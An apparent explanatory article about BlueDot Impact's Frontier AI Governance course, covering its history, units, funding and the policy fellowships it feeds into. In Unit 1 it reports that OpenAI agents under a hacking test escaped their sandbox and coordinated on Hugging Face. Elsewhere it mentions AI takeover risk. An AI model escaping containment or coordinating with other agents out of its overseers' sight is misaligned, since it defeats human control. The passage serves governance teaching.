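# BlueDot Impact's AI Governance Course as a First Step into AI Policy Careers

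## BlueDot Impact and the history of its governance course

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. AI governance means the laws, policies, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. BlueDot's governance course is now called Frontier AI Governance, and people who want to work on AI policy in the UK, the EU or the US often start with it. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which only a handful of companies build. The course covers these systems and what may follow them, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. BlueDot points applicants elsewhere if they want help with corporate compliance or problems such as biased hiring software.

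People do this work in several kinds of institution. A civil servant might draft rules for AI developers or prepare for a treaty negotiation. A think-tank researcher might study whether governments could track the computer chips that large models need, and someone at an AI company might set out which tests a model must pass before release. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* lists alumni employers including the European Commission, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), the American research organisation RAND, the United Nations, NATO, OpenAI and Anthropic. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, the page for a different course, has the same list, so the list is a better guide to who hires in the field than to where governance students went.

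### From reading groups to a twelve-week course

BlueDot Impact describes its founders as "a handful of us at Cambridge" who wanted to work on AI safety but found the important arguments scattered across the internet, with no courses and few people to talk to. They started reading groups. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, put together a structured reading list, and after a small trial the organisers opened the programme to 168 participants around the world in the summer of 2021. Participants met online every week in cohorts of about five, with a facilitator to lead the discussion. The governance course began when the organisers wrote a short syllabus to replace the last three weeks for cohorts of applicants who cared more about policy than about technical research.

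The same team, which had also been running a course on alternative proteins, set up BlueDot Impact in 2022. BlueDot Impact said the new organisation would let the team focus solely on courses. Some readers of the announcement objected to the name because an unrelated Canadian company that tracks infectious diseases already used it. The organisation expanded into AI governance in 2023, according to its *About us* page, though its founders had been running governance cohorts since 2021.

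BlueDot Impact (2023) invited applications for a twelve-week governance course to run from July to September 2023. It was one of several courses that BlueDot had just renamed from AGI Safety Fundamentals to AI Safety Fundamentals. Participants spent around five hours a week on the course, with eight weeks of reading and small-group discussion and four weeks on their own project. BlueDot wanted people with policy experience, technical people curious about governance, and students or others early in their careers. It grouped participants by how much they already knew about policy.

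One participant's copy of the syllabus, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, lists between 60 and 100 minutes of material a week. The first three weeks covered how neural networks learn, how AI might worsen existing catastrophic risks, and why it is hard to make a system safe or even to measure whether it is. Participants then read about policy, starting with safety standards and tests for dangerous capabilities, followed by "non-proliferation" (mostly controls on advanced chips) and international agreements, including how an inspector might verify that nobody is secretly training a large model. The seventh week covered other proposals, including an essay by Katja Grace on slowing AI down. The last week gave career advice, with separate reading for the US, Europe and China.

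The course kept this format through 2024, still at around five hours a week. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course* involved two to three hours of reading and exercises plus a two-hour video call, and BlueDot planned to run a round every three or four months. BlueDot had designed the curriculum with specialists at the University of Cambridge and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Other teachers could reuse the curriculum, and Nie, in *AI Governance*, published slides and activities from a 2024 course at Sciences Po, the French university, to accompany BlueDot's 2023 readings.

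### The Fast-Track and the self-paced version

In early 2025, BlueDot also ran the course in a single working week. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track* had two hours of reading and a 90-minute discussion each day. BlueDot advertised this as around 15 hours, although the daily figures add up to 17.5. Applicants had to know more than those applying for the longer course. They needed BlueDot's introduction to transformative AI or an equivalent, and a basic understanding of how governments work. The schedule listed six one-week runs, the first starting on 13 January and the last on 24 February.

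Both versions were free, with an optional payment at the end. BlueDot said each participant cost it roughly £600 on both the five-day and the twelve-week course, so the figure was probably an average across courses.

People could also read alone, because BlueDot had always kept the curriculum public. When someone commenting on the 2023 announcement asked whether they could skip the video calls because their English was weak, they were advised to work through the material in their own time. BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* (2025) was the later self-paced edition, which required only a free account. BlueDot last updated it in April 2025.

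The 2025 syllabus kept some of the 2023 texts. Its third unit, *Foundations of AI Governance*, included Ben Buchanan's paper on the "AI triad" of algorithms, data and computing power, which had opened the 2023 course. The proposals in the seventh unit, *Proposals to Govern AI*, had changed more. The unit still covered computing power and international institutions, but it added "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to adopt certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. It also added *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, which both argue at length against building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) any time soon. The closest text in the 2023 course was Grace's essay.

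### The 2025 rethink

By this time, BlueDot's staff had come to think that the whole set of courses was too narrow. BlueDot Impact attributed the change to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024, whose coding and mathematics scores surprised even specialists. The staff then interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety about how soon dangerous AI might arrive, how much it would cost to keep under control, how fast the technology would spread to bad actors, and how much evidence governments would want before they acted.

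The experts disagreed on strategy. Those most worried about bad actors leaned towards central government control over who may train and deploy advanced AI, while those most worried about concentrated power preferred to decentralise training and make society more resilient. BlueDot's answer was "defence in depth", an idea from nuclear and aviation safety that uses several independent layers of protection so that the failure of one does not cause disaster. Under BlueDot's five layers, society should prevent the training of dangerous models, detect dangerous capabilities, constrain what dangerous systems can do, withstand the harm they cause, and adapt to a world with AGI. This gave BlueDot a reason to train people for both camps, though it did not settle the experts' disagreement.

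BlueDot planned a new set of courses based on the framework: a two-hour introduction for everybody, four foundation courses (AGI Strategy, AI Governance, Defensive Engineering and Technical AI Safety), and advanced courses after those. It thought governance mattered to all five layers of the framework. In a mid-2025 advertisement for a senior governance specialist, BlueDot said it hoped to train about 100,000 people a year by 2027, mostly through the two-hour introduction. The planned Defensive Engineering course was not in BlueDot's online catalogue in July 2026.

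AGI Strategy launched in the second half of 2025. BlueDot Impact paired it with a $1 million fund for new projects and sought company founders as well as career changers. The 25-hour course, taken over five days or five weeks, covers why companies are racing to build AGI, what could go wrong and what might help. BlueDot describes it as the place where most people start. A newer course outline replaces the earlier fourth unit, "Defence in Depth", with "Strategies for the AGI Transition", which has sections on the technical challenge, the pace of development and objections.

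### The relaunch as Frontier AI Governance

The governance course had returned under its present name, Frontier AI Governance, by the spring of 2026. The name appears on a copy of the course page from 20 March held by Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The course outline from that spring has six units, the last of which is BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point*. BlueDot had not quite finished writing at that point, and three questions in the fifth unit, on international governance, state control of AGI and the geopolitics of dangerous capabilities, were still marked "wip" (work in progress).

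The new course was narrower than the old one and harder to enter. In 2026, BlueDot was rejecting about 75% of applicants, and it thought most of them had picked the wrong course.

BlueDot first made its AGI Strategy course a prerequisite for the governance course, in July 2026 only recommended taking it first, and now requires no earlier course. The governance course has also grown from 25 hours in the July catalogue to about 40. People who took it in 2024 and in late 2026 took quite different courses, so an account of it is of little use without a date.

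### Size, money and location

BlueDot's own totals disagree with one another, partly because they come from a period of fast growth.

| Date | People trained, all courses | Money raised | Staff | Where BlueDot gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | over 5,000 | $10M | 5 | Job advert (BlueDot Impact) |
| Late 2025 | not given | $34M | 5 | Post on start-ups (BlueDot Impact) |
| Spring 2026 | over 7,000 | not given | not given | Profile for jobseekers (BlueDot Impact) |
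| July 2026 | over 5,000 | $35M | not given | Course catalogue (BlueDot Impact) |
| November 2026 | over 10,000 | $71M | 20 | About page (BlueDot Impact) |

The July 2026 row almost certainly comes from an out-of-date catalogue, because BlueDot had already been using "over 5,000" a year earlier and had since moved on to 7,000. The early figures are consistent. BlueDot counts 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, which makes 4,800, close to the total it gave in mid-2025. That total has roughly doubled since. On its AGI Strategy page, BlueDot claims both 12,000 people trained and "10,000+ alumni" without explaining the difference.

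These totals cover every BlueDot course, including technical AI safety and biosecurity. BlueDot publishes no figure for governance alone, and no one can work it out from the totals, which combine people from courses of very different lengths.

Most of the early money came from Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. After a first grant in 2022, it gave £300,000 in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)*. Open Philanthropy (2024) then recommended £3.87 million, about $5 million, over two years. The funder changed that amount in February 2025, to about $2.5 million according to Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, records a much larger grant later in 2025, of $25.6 million over three years. Added to the $10 million that BlueDot reported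 in mid-2025, this accounts for the $35 million in the July catalogue.

That leaves about $36 million of the present $71 million total, and BlueDot does not name the donors on its About page. Part of this money may be for grants to other people. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Coefficient Giving transferred its career-transition funding programme to BlueDot, along with a grant of unstated size to support it. BlueDot says it has awarded $12.6 million in grants so far. The $71 million is therefore a poor measure of what BlueDot spends on teaching.

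BlueDot's staff has grown along with its funding. Its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, wrote in October 2026 that the team had grown from 6 to 20 in six months and would reach around 50 within a year. Manifund counted 18 names on BlueDot's About page on 1 November, so 20 may be slightly high.

BlueDot Impact says it moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, and it is building a campus there for more than 200 people. Most of its staff work in San Francisco or London. It had moved from Cambridge to London in 2023, and BlueDot Impact Ltd, which ran the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, was a UK nonprofit. Many descriptions still place BlueDot in London. The July 2026 catalogue listed London as the headquarters and San Francisco as a second office, but its other figures were old, so it is weak evidence against the move.

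## What participants read, write and discuss

In its late-2026 form, Frontier AI Governance is a free online course of about 40 hours, split into six units. For each unit, participants spend four to five hours on readings and exercises and then meet their cohort for a two-hour live discussion. They can take one unit a week or one a day. Both versions cover the same material, so the daily version takes six to seven hours a day and is hard to combine with a job. A facilitator, whom BlueDot now calls a Teaching Fellow, leads each discussion. BlueDot says its Teaching Fellows work in AI governance.

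### Getting a place

Applicants tell BlueDot when they are free, and it tries to find them a group that fits. It runs many groups across time zones, with no single meeting time. In 2023, it also sorted people by how much they knew about policy, but it now mentions only availability, so an engineer may well end up in a group with a diplomat.

BlueDot requires no technical qualification, though it says some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks will help. The course is meant for engineers, researchers and founders who are curious about policy, professionals from fields such as law, national security or journalism, and people still deciding whether to enter AI governance. BlueDot wants all of them to be ready to write, and to defend and revise their views in front of others.

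According to BlueDot Impact's *Is the Frontier AI Governance course right for you?*, the course rejected 75% of applicants in the first half of 2026. The course page gives no acceptance rate, and the odds may have changed since BlueDot stopped requiring applicants to take another course first. BlueDot looks for people whose main question is how to govern AI that might be smarter than people within a few years. Someone who wants to write their employer's chatbot policy probably won't fit, however experienced they are.

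Applicants who are not accepted can still read the full course with a free account, but they miss the discussions and the feedback on their writing.

BlueDot Impact issues certificates that participants can share publicly, and its *Certificate* was part of the last unit in May 2026. It promises a certificate to everyone who completes its AGI Strategy course. The governance course page lists no minimum number of discussions or exercises, but BlueDot has a separate attendance policy that is worth reading before applying if a participant expects to miss a session.

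Other organisations can teach the same syllabus. AI Safety Montréal's *Frontier AI Governance course* is an in-person version for 12 people, on six Tuesday evenings from 17 November to 22 December 2026. Participants do the same preparation, but each session lasts three hours instead of two. Under BlueDot Impact's *Running Versions of Our Courses (2026)*, an independent group can issue its own certificate mentioning BlueDot's curriculum but cannot certify that someone has completed a BlueDot course.

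### Units 1 and 2: the evidence and the institutions

BlueDot Impact's *State of Play at the Frontier* opens the course with political scientist Allan Dafoe's overview of AI governance and Ajeya Cotra's *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, which discusses how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Participants then learn how researchers measure what models can do, through an explainer on safety evaluations and a piece by Helen Toner on "jaggedness", the tendency of AI systems to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder.

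Most of the practical work in Unit 1 concerns a single incident. In June and July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills escaped their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) and coordinated with each other on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Participants read an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. They also read OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a document released two months after the incident that describes the new model and the tests it went through.

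BlueDot Impact's *The Hugging Face Incident and the System Card* tells participants to read the system card as if they had to brief someone important the next day. They look at what OpenAI claims, how good its evidence is, and how it presents the information, such as what it puts up front, where its wording is vague and what it leaves out. They use a template to evaluate at least one claim. For METR's report, they note which questions the investigators left open and what else a government would need to know. The written exercise is a short briefing for a decision-maker, and in the live discussion the group plays a fictional oversight board.

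BlueDot had added the incident to the syllabus by the autumn, which is fast for any course. A student working through a Harvard club's adaptation of BlueDot Impact's earlier governance curriculum complained in *Governance Course—Week 1 Reflections* that the sources already felt a bit outdated because new reasoning models had come out since. The student stopped doing the write-ups after the first week because they took too long. Accounts by people who took the 2026 course are hard to find, so there is little independent evidence of how well the new readings work in a group.

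Unit 2 moves from the models to the people who might control them. BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* starts with an article by Arnold and Llerena on whether any law required anyone to report the Hugging Face incident, which they say is "unclear". BlueDot wants participants to remember throughout that an institution may have the legal authority to act without having the staff, access or technical skill to do so. For instance, a regulator might be able to demand a company's test results but employ nobody who can interpret them. Participants draw a map of the companies, governments and international bodies involved, showing what each can do and what it depends on.

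The "windows" in the title are periods when new policy is politically possible. Anton Leicht describes those for federal AI legislation in the US through 2027. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer explain how China uses standards and evaluations where other countries might pass a statute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, sets out what the UK can do abroad without new legislation. None of the core readings in this unit is mainly about the EU. BlueDot says the course draws heavily on US examples, so someone who hopes to work in Brussels will have to learn much of the EU material elsewhere.

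### Unit 3: comparing whole strategies

In Unit 3, participants compare plans for getting through the arrival of very powerful AI. BlueDot Impact allows three hours for the three core readings in *Visions of Victory* and assigns only selected parts of the first two.

They begin with an essay. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and use the time to become capable of regulating it well. In practice, that means recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing, getting better information out of developers and designing flexible legal powers. The argument needs four assumptions:

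- There is a real possibility that AI will bring a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to deal with them.
- A technology with this much military importance will end up under some government oversight in any case.
- The necessary institutions take years to build, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

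Winter and Bullock call the strategy radical because they want governments to put almost unlimited money, effort and political capital into preparation. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being a waste would still be worth taking, because the remaining 5% could affect the most important invention in history. The only downside they take seriously is harm to innovation.

They reject leaving AI to the market because nobody would treat nuclear weapons that way. They also oppose strict rules now, because governments are bad at predicting technology and find it hard to change course later. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act, a 1992 US law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They say that even people who want a ban on frontier development should support their policies, since a ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That is less obvious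 than they suggest, because a campaign that puts almost unlimited political capital into preparation may leave little for anything else.

Participants then try to place this strategy on a map from *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a paper by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The paper describes nine "strategic visions", or high-level views about how to reach a world with powerful AI safely. One axis of the map runs from private to government control, and the other from centralised to distributed development.

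Winter and Bullock discuss two proposals that are far apart. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the US government should and will take transformative AI away from private companies and run one enormous project itself, which puts his proposal in the corner for centralised government control. Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, wants to avoid that kind of closed project and develop technologies that favour defence over attack, which would put his proposal near the opposite corner. Radical optionality is harder to place. Under it, companies go on developing AI much as they do now while governments prepare to step in, so its position could move a long way depending on what happens.

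Delaney and colleagues also rate each vision red, yellow or green on feasibility and on three risks: that AI systems with goals of their own take over, that competition over AI leads to war, and that a small group uses AI to seize power. They describe the ratings as subjective. Participants can dispute them, and still have to decide for themselves whether, say, a lower risk of takeover is worth a higher risk of concentrated power. The two axes also leave out geopolitics, which Delaney and colleagues count among the ways the visions differ.

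BlueDot then directs participants to the part of the report about policies that make sense under several visions. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of them. Widening the US lead over China looks less valuable under visions based on preserving a balance of power. This part of the report may be the most useful reading in the unit for someone choosing a first job, because they can work on security without deciding which vision is right.

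The last core reading covers smaller proposals. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compares five American proposals by their assumptions about who should oversee AI, who should take part and whether the mechanism would work.

After this survey, participants examine two plans more closely. In BlueDot Impact's *Face off*, they assume that international coordination is possible and choose between "Plan S", a moratorium on frontier development, and "Plan A", in which development continues only under verified safety conditions. Both plans come from *AI 2040*, a set of scenarios that expresses sympathy for Plan S but recommends Plan A. So that Plan S is also represented by a supporter, BlueDot adds a summary of a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research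 Institute (MIRI), which wants a moratorium.

For each plan, participants trace the steps from the first government action to the good outcome. They identify the step that would be hardest to secure and the failure that would do the most damage. They compare how well governments could check compliance, how much power each plan concentrates, and what would have to happen before development could restart or speed up. They may reject both plans, but must then name a premise the plans share, say why it is wrong and explain what follows.

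The unit also includes BlueDot Impact's *Argue it out (with yourself)*. AI Safety Montréal describes the exercise for this unit as making the best case for a view you disagree with. A participant who prefers Plan A might write in favour of the moratorium, and would have to explain how inspectors could detect a country secretly breaking it. Policy staff often have to set out options they dislike, so the practice is useful even for participants who do not change their minds.

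### Unit 4: plans under pressure

Participants next test their preferred plan against an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research and capabilities grow too fast for institutions to keep up. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe this scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* pairs CSET's models of automated research with OpenAI's account of its own work as evidence on whether anything like this has begun. BlueDot warns that more code and experiments do not necessarily speed up progress proportionately, since people and computing power may still be bottlenecks. It also tells participants to check how OpenAI chose the tasks it measured.

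*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is about what might keep the peace if countries race anyway. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a form of deterrence in which a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the effort, by cyberattack or even bombing data centres. The BlueDot staff member who annotated the reading list thinks this already roughly describes the world, but adds that the red lines are unclear, that rivals would struggle to see what the others are doing, and that sabotage only delays progress. Michael Nielsen's essay challenges most of the syllabus. He thinks the basic danger is the power that deep knowledge gives to whoever has it, and that rules about who may deploy a model cannot contain knowledge once it exists.

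In BlueDot Impact's *Exercise* for this unit, participants assume that the explosion has started, find the first point at which their chosen plan fails, and try to repair it. Someone who chose radical optionality would quickly run into its fourth assumption, that institutions take years to build. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. The participant might add emergency powers that take effect when a test shows that an AI system has a certain capability. They would then have to say who holds those powers, what information the holders need and who oversees them. Here BlueDot uses a post about agents in general, in which Richard Ngo describes centralised agents as more efficient and distributed agents as more robust. BlueDot says that applying this to governance is its own idea, not Ngo's.

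The result is a one-page brief on how the plan must change to survive, and what that would cost. BlueDot asks for the features of a framework, not draft legislation. That is reasonable for an exercise of about an hour, but it leaves out a skill some practitioners value. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, by a facilitator of several BlueDot cohorts, describes officials who have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. In the facilitator's experience, giving them finished advice or a fully drafted law is often the most effective approach.

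### Unit 5: taking a position

In Unit 5, participants choose a debate. On 27 August 2026, BlueDot Impact had two debates ready. The three that had been unfinished in the spring, including the one on international governance, were still marked as work in progress. The Montréal group, which uses the September version of the syllabus, chooses between the two finished debates. Participants interested in treaties and diplomacy are therefore limited in this unit to the treaty readings in the debate on slowing AI down.

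For that debate, BlueDot Impact's *When, if ever, should frontier development be slowed* starts with short documents. In one, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies call on the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing development. Participants compare it with Anthropic's conditional promises about its own models, OpenAI's report of what it did to pace its work, and MIRI's draft treaty. An essay by Joe Carlsmith helps them distinguish restraint by one company from restraint by all of them together.

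Participants then write roughly one page proposing a way to slow development or defending its continuation. If they propose a restriction, they have to specify what it covers, who decides, on what evidence, and what would allow work to resume. They test it against OpenAI's account by working out what the rule would have stopped and what would have continued or moved elsewhere. They also have to answer the strongest objection from either Nick Bostrom or Nora Belrose. A pause could delay important benefits or hinder safety research. It could also create an "overhang", in which computing power and ideas build up unused and capabilities jump as soon as the pause ends.

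The other finished debate is about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. BlueDot Impact's *How should we handle open weights as models get more capable?* treats the question of whether to have such models at all as settled, because many good ones already exist. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues propose judging them by marginal risk, the danger they add to what people could already do without them. Nathan Lambert finds that open models, a field Chinese developers dominate, consistently trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. Ryan Greenblatt sets out the conditions under which releasing a model would become too dangerous. Participants state a position, say what would change their mind, and check whether the position fits the strategic vision they preferred in Unit 3. For example, someone who wanted AI development under tight central control and now supports open release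 would need to reconcile the two.

### Unit 6: a plan for the participant

By Unit 6, a participant who has done all the exercises has produced a briefing, a map of institutions, a defence of a view they reject and two one-page papers. In this unit, they use that work to decide what to do themselves. BlueDot Impact tells them to spend one or two hours writing answers to a long list of questions, in note form if they like.

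Participants spend about 20 minutes writing what they now believe, including two or three uncertainties that would significantly change their view if resolved. They take another 15 minutes to list three to five things that need doing, and ask whether anyone is already doing them well and what is holding the work up. They spend the last 25 minutes on their own skills, contacts and location, how many hours a week they have, and whether they can afford to go without a salary. Some questions are meant to stop them hedging, such as what one thing they would work on if they could do nothing else for six months, and how they would spend a $1 million grant.

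Participants use these answers to write down a specific action for the next 30 days and a six-month plan for getting into a position to contribute. The action might be applying for a particular job, contacting a particular person or publishing an article. They share the document with their group, whose members look for the strongest argument that the plan is wrong. Members might argue that the problem matters less than the participant thinks, or that someone else is better placed to solve it. Participants then submit the document to BlueDot.

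This is the course's main career exercise. Its readings again lean towards the US. They include a guide to American AI policy employers from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and advice from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people in US government. BlueDot Impact's *Next Steps* is a short list of fellowships, which offer the longer mentored work that a 40-hour course cannot. BlueDot says the course does not include a full-time research placement.

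Participants may still not know what to do after writing a plan. The facilitator in *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* says the biggest difficulty for participants is "what next?", even for very experienced people from diplomacy and defence. The facilitator does not specify which BlueDot courses they teach. They think the courses are great but are reluctant to send people on to another one. They often suggest starting a Substack newsletter, which is also one of BlueDot's examples of a 30-day action.

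## From the course to a policy job in the UK, EU or US

### What the recommenders say

Organisations that advise on AI policy careers mostly recommend the course as preparation. *Want to upskill in AI policy?*, an April 2026 list of 57 resources from 80,000 Hours, puts it first among courses and part-time projects to "build experience and test your interest in policy". Other suggestions in that group include reading a think-tank report and writing a short response. 80,000 Hours has a separate list of fellowships for people trying to break into the field, which are usually paid and sometimes include a placement in a policy job.

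80,000 Hours also lists the course first among the "top recommendations" for further learning in two career reviews, *AI policy and strategy research* and *AI policy in the US government*. It calls the course selective and thinks it suits people seriously considering AI governance work. The reviews' separate advice on getting hired is mostly about fellowships, experience and contacts. For research jobs, 80,000 Hours considers earlier research experience the most important qualification, and a 40-hour course can provide very little of that.

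80,000 Hours names some places where alumni have worked, such as RAND and CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models. It does not say how many alumni have worked at these places or what else they had done. The list has some value because it reflects what its advisers most often recommend. But Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and a large donor to BlueDot, so the recommendation is not fully independent.

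Some programmes build on the course. AIGS, a Canadian group that works on AI policy, recommends taking BlueDot's governance course before its own self-paced one and assumes that level of knowledge. The Canadian course covers what BlueDot leaves out, such as who shapes AI policy in Canada and what a middle-sized country can do. AIGS last updated its course in October 2025, so it is recommending BlueDot's older course.

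ML4Good (2026) runs free eight-day residential bootcamps for about 20 people, with a governance and strategy track. It looks for applicants who have taken a first step into AI safety, such as a BlueDot course, a university course, events with a student group or a lot of reading.

### The UK

In Unit 6, BlueDot Impact points participants to four fellowship providers: the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Horizon, IAPS and Talos. GovAI, the main one in the UK, runs three-month fellowships in London twice a year. Fellows on its research track choose their own project, while those on its applied track work on projects proposed by GovAI or its partners, which have included the UK AI Security Institute. The applied track is open to people with backgrounds in communications, operations or fundraising.

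Applicants can come from anywhere in the world. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* offers sponsorship for a three-month temporary work visa, though fellows may have to stay in the country where they apply while they wait for it. The visa doesn't cover a job afterwards, so fellows who rely on it would need separate permission to stay and work in London.

ERA is a ten-week research fellowship in Cambridge for people at any career stage with technical or other specialist knowledge. According to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), it covers meals, transport, visas and research costs. 80,000 Hours also recommends the policy stream at Pivotal, another UK research fellowship. For lawyers, LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, runs a winter research fellowship in Cambridge. It pays £1,000 a week, plus £7,000 for fellows who have to move there.

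All of these providers select people partly on what they can already do. Someone who finishes BlueDot's course has a few short papers to show but knows only a little about how Whitehall works. They would need to learn what each department is responsible for, and preferably meet some of the people who work there.

### The EU

Talos is the best-known entry programme in Brussels. According to *Talos Fellowship*, fellows take an eight-week online course in AI policy and write a policy brief they can publish. They then spend a week in Brussels meeting people who work in the field. After that, they can take a paid placement of four to six months at an organisation such as The Future Society or the Centre for European Policy Studies.

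The online part of Talos overlaps with BlueDot's course, so the main reason to apply is the placement. Talos strongly prefers EU citizens because some of the most important jobs are open only to them. Applicants must have finished an undergraduate degree.

The placements are also expensive, which limits how many people Talos can help. Talos, which focuses on junior to mid-level people, says a six-month junior placement costs €20,000. It planned a 2026 budget of €2.5 million and expected to raise about 80% of that from previous donors.

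### The US

The US has the widest choice of programmes and the strictest entry conditions. 80,000 Hours says most federal jobs require US citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or travel there regularly. Many think tanks hire non-citizens, and some congressional offices hire green card holders, though these jobs are harder for green card holders to get than for citizens.

Jobs in Congress are nearly always partisan, and a past donation to one party can shut someone out of many jobs with the other. Some national security jobs require a clearance that takes many months, and current marijuana use will generally disqualify a candidate even if their state allows it. A course on AI cannot remove these barriers, so candidates would do well to check for them before spending a year preparing for a particular job.

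The Horizon Fellowship addresses some of the other difficulties. According to Rutgers University, it funds one to two years of full-time work in an executive branch office, a congressional office or a think tank. Fellows first train remotely and part-time, learning how the federal government works and practising skills such as memo writing (Opportunity Desk, 2026). They then choose which host organisations to pursue, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews.

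Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) puts Horizon's matching rate at nearly 100%, so the hard part is getting selected. Horizon selects applicants through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. In the 2026 round, fellows received $113,000 a year and junior fellows $75,000, according to Opportunity Desk. Horizon does not sponsor work visas.

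80,000 Hours lists TechCongress alongside Horizon as a full-time Washington fellowship of a year or more. In 2026, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship also offered experienced AI, cybersecurity and policy professionals one-year jobs in federal offices, according to fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026).

GovAI's Washington fellowship is shorter, at three months, and takes about 20 people at a time. The stipend for the winter 2027 round is $21,000, and applicants must already have the legal right to take part (Opportunities for Youth, 2026), so the visa help that GovAI offers in London is not available. GovAI also has a free part-time programme for people who already work in US policy. It takes five hours a week for 12 weeks, much like BlueDot's old governance course. It may be the better choice for someone with a job in Washington, because they might later work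 with the other participants.

The three-month IAPS fellowship is the easiest of these for someone abroad. Opportunities for Africans says fellows can take part in Washington or remotely, but everyone has to attend the first two weeks in person. IAPS can legally support fellows in many countries, according to Opportunities for Youth. Wildeford writes in *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy* that its fellows range from recent graduates to senior professionals.

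### When to apply

By early December 2026, most of the next rounds had already closed.

| Programme | Place | Dates | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS fellowship | Washington or remote | 1 June–21 August 2026 | 2 February 2026 | Opportunities for Africans |
| ML4Good governance track | France | 14–22 September and 19–27 October 2026 | 1 July 2026 | ML4Good |
| AI Rapid Response Fellowship | US federal offices | One year | 22 July 2026 | fundsforNGOs |
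| Horizon Fellowship | Washington | Training from January 2027, job from spring or summer | 30 August 2026 | Rutgers University |
| ERA | Cambridge | 18 January–26 March 2027 | 13 September 2026 | Larkin |
| LawAI winter fellowship | Cambridge | 1 February–9 April 2027 | 12 October 2026 | LawAI |
| GovAI summer fellowships | London or Washington | 7 June–27 August 2027 | 22 November 2026 | GovAI |

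Someone who applied to Horizon in August 2026 might not start work until the following summer. Larkin gives 15 November as the deadline for a round of BlueDot's Frontier AI Governance course, a week before the deadline for GovAI's summer fellowships, so anyone who planned to finish the course before applying had to miss those fellowships. Applying for a fellowship during the course, or even before it, is usually better. When nothing is open, Larkin recommends filling in the expression-of-interest forms that nearly every programme keeps.

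IAPS may be the next to open applications if it follows last year's calendar. Talos closed applications on 25 October 2025 and 27 April 2026, which suggests another round in the spring.

### An example: a lawyer in Brussels

An EU citizen who has spent five years as a competition lawyer in Brussels might take the weekly version of the course in the evenings and finish in January 2027. They would then be able to read a system card critically and explain the case for and against slowing AI development. They would also have a six-month plan, with the goal of working on the rules for the most capable models.

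Course graduates who want an EU policy job first need to learn how the EU's system works. They could redo the Unit 2 map for Brussels, showing who enforces the EU's AI Act, what information those officials can demand and where they depend on the companies. A competition lawyer who has dealt with the Commission before has an advantage.

They also need a piece of work that shows what they can do. The lawyer could publish a detailed analysis of whether EU law required anyone to report the Hugging Face incident. This would take several weekends, but it would be much closer to what a policy employer needs than a one-page exercise.

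80,000 Hours suggests sending such work to people whose judgment you respect. If you have no encouraging feedback after a month or so, it advises against spending much more time on solitary research, because many people do better work with mentors and colleagues.

Building contacts takes longer. 80,000 Hours says 20 to 30 informal conversations are not unusual for someone breaking into a new part of Washington, and there is no obvious reason to expect far fewer in Brussels. The lawyer's cohort might provide one or two of these conversations, but cohort members may live anywhere.

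In the spring, the lawyer applies to Talos. EU Bubble Jobs' *Talos Network is hiring a Talos Fellow (Trainee)* lists four stages, starting with an application form that includes a CV and short essays. Shortlisted candidates do a test task of about 90 minutes and a half-hour automated interview, then a live interview. Some also interview with the placement organisation. The course should help with the essays. The article on reporting rules should help more with the test task, because writing it required the lawyer to turn a legal question into advice.

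LawAI's fellowship might suit this person even better, but its winter round closed before they finished the course. 80,000 Hours describes the fellowship as seasonal, so they could look out for the next round. Either way, they would probably have to leave their firm or negotiate several months off.

### Whether the course is too general

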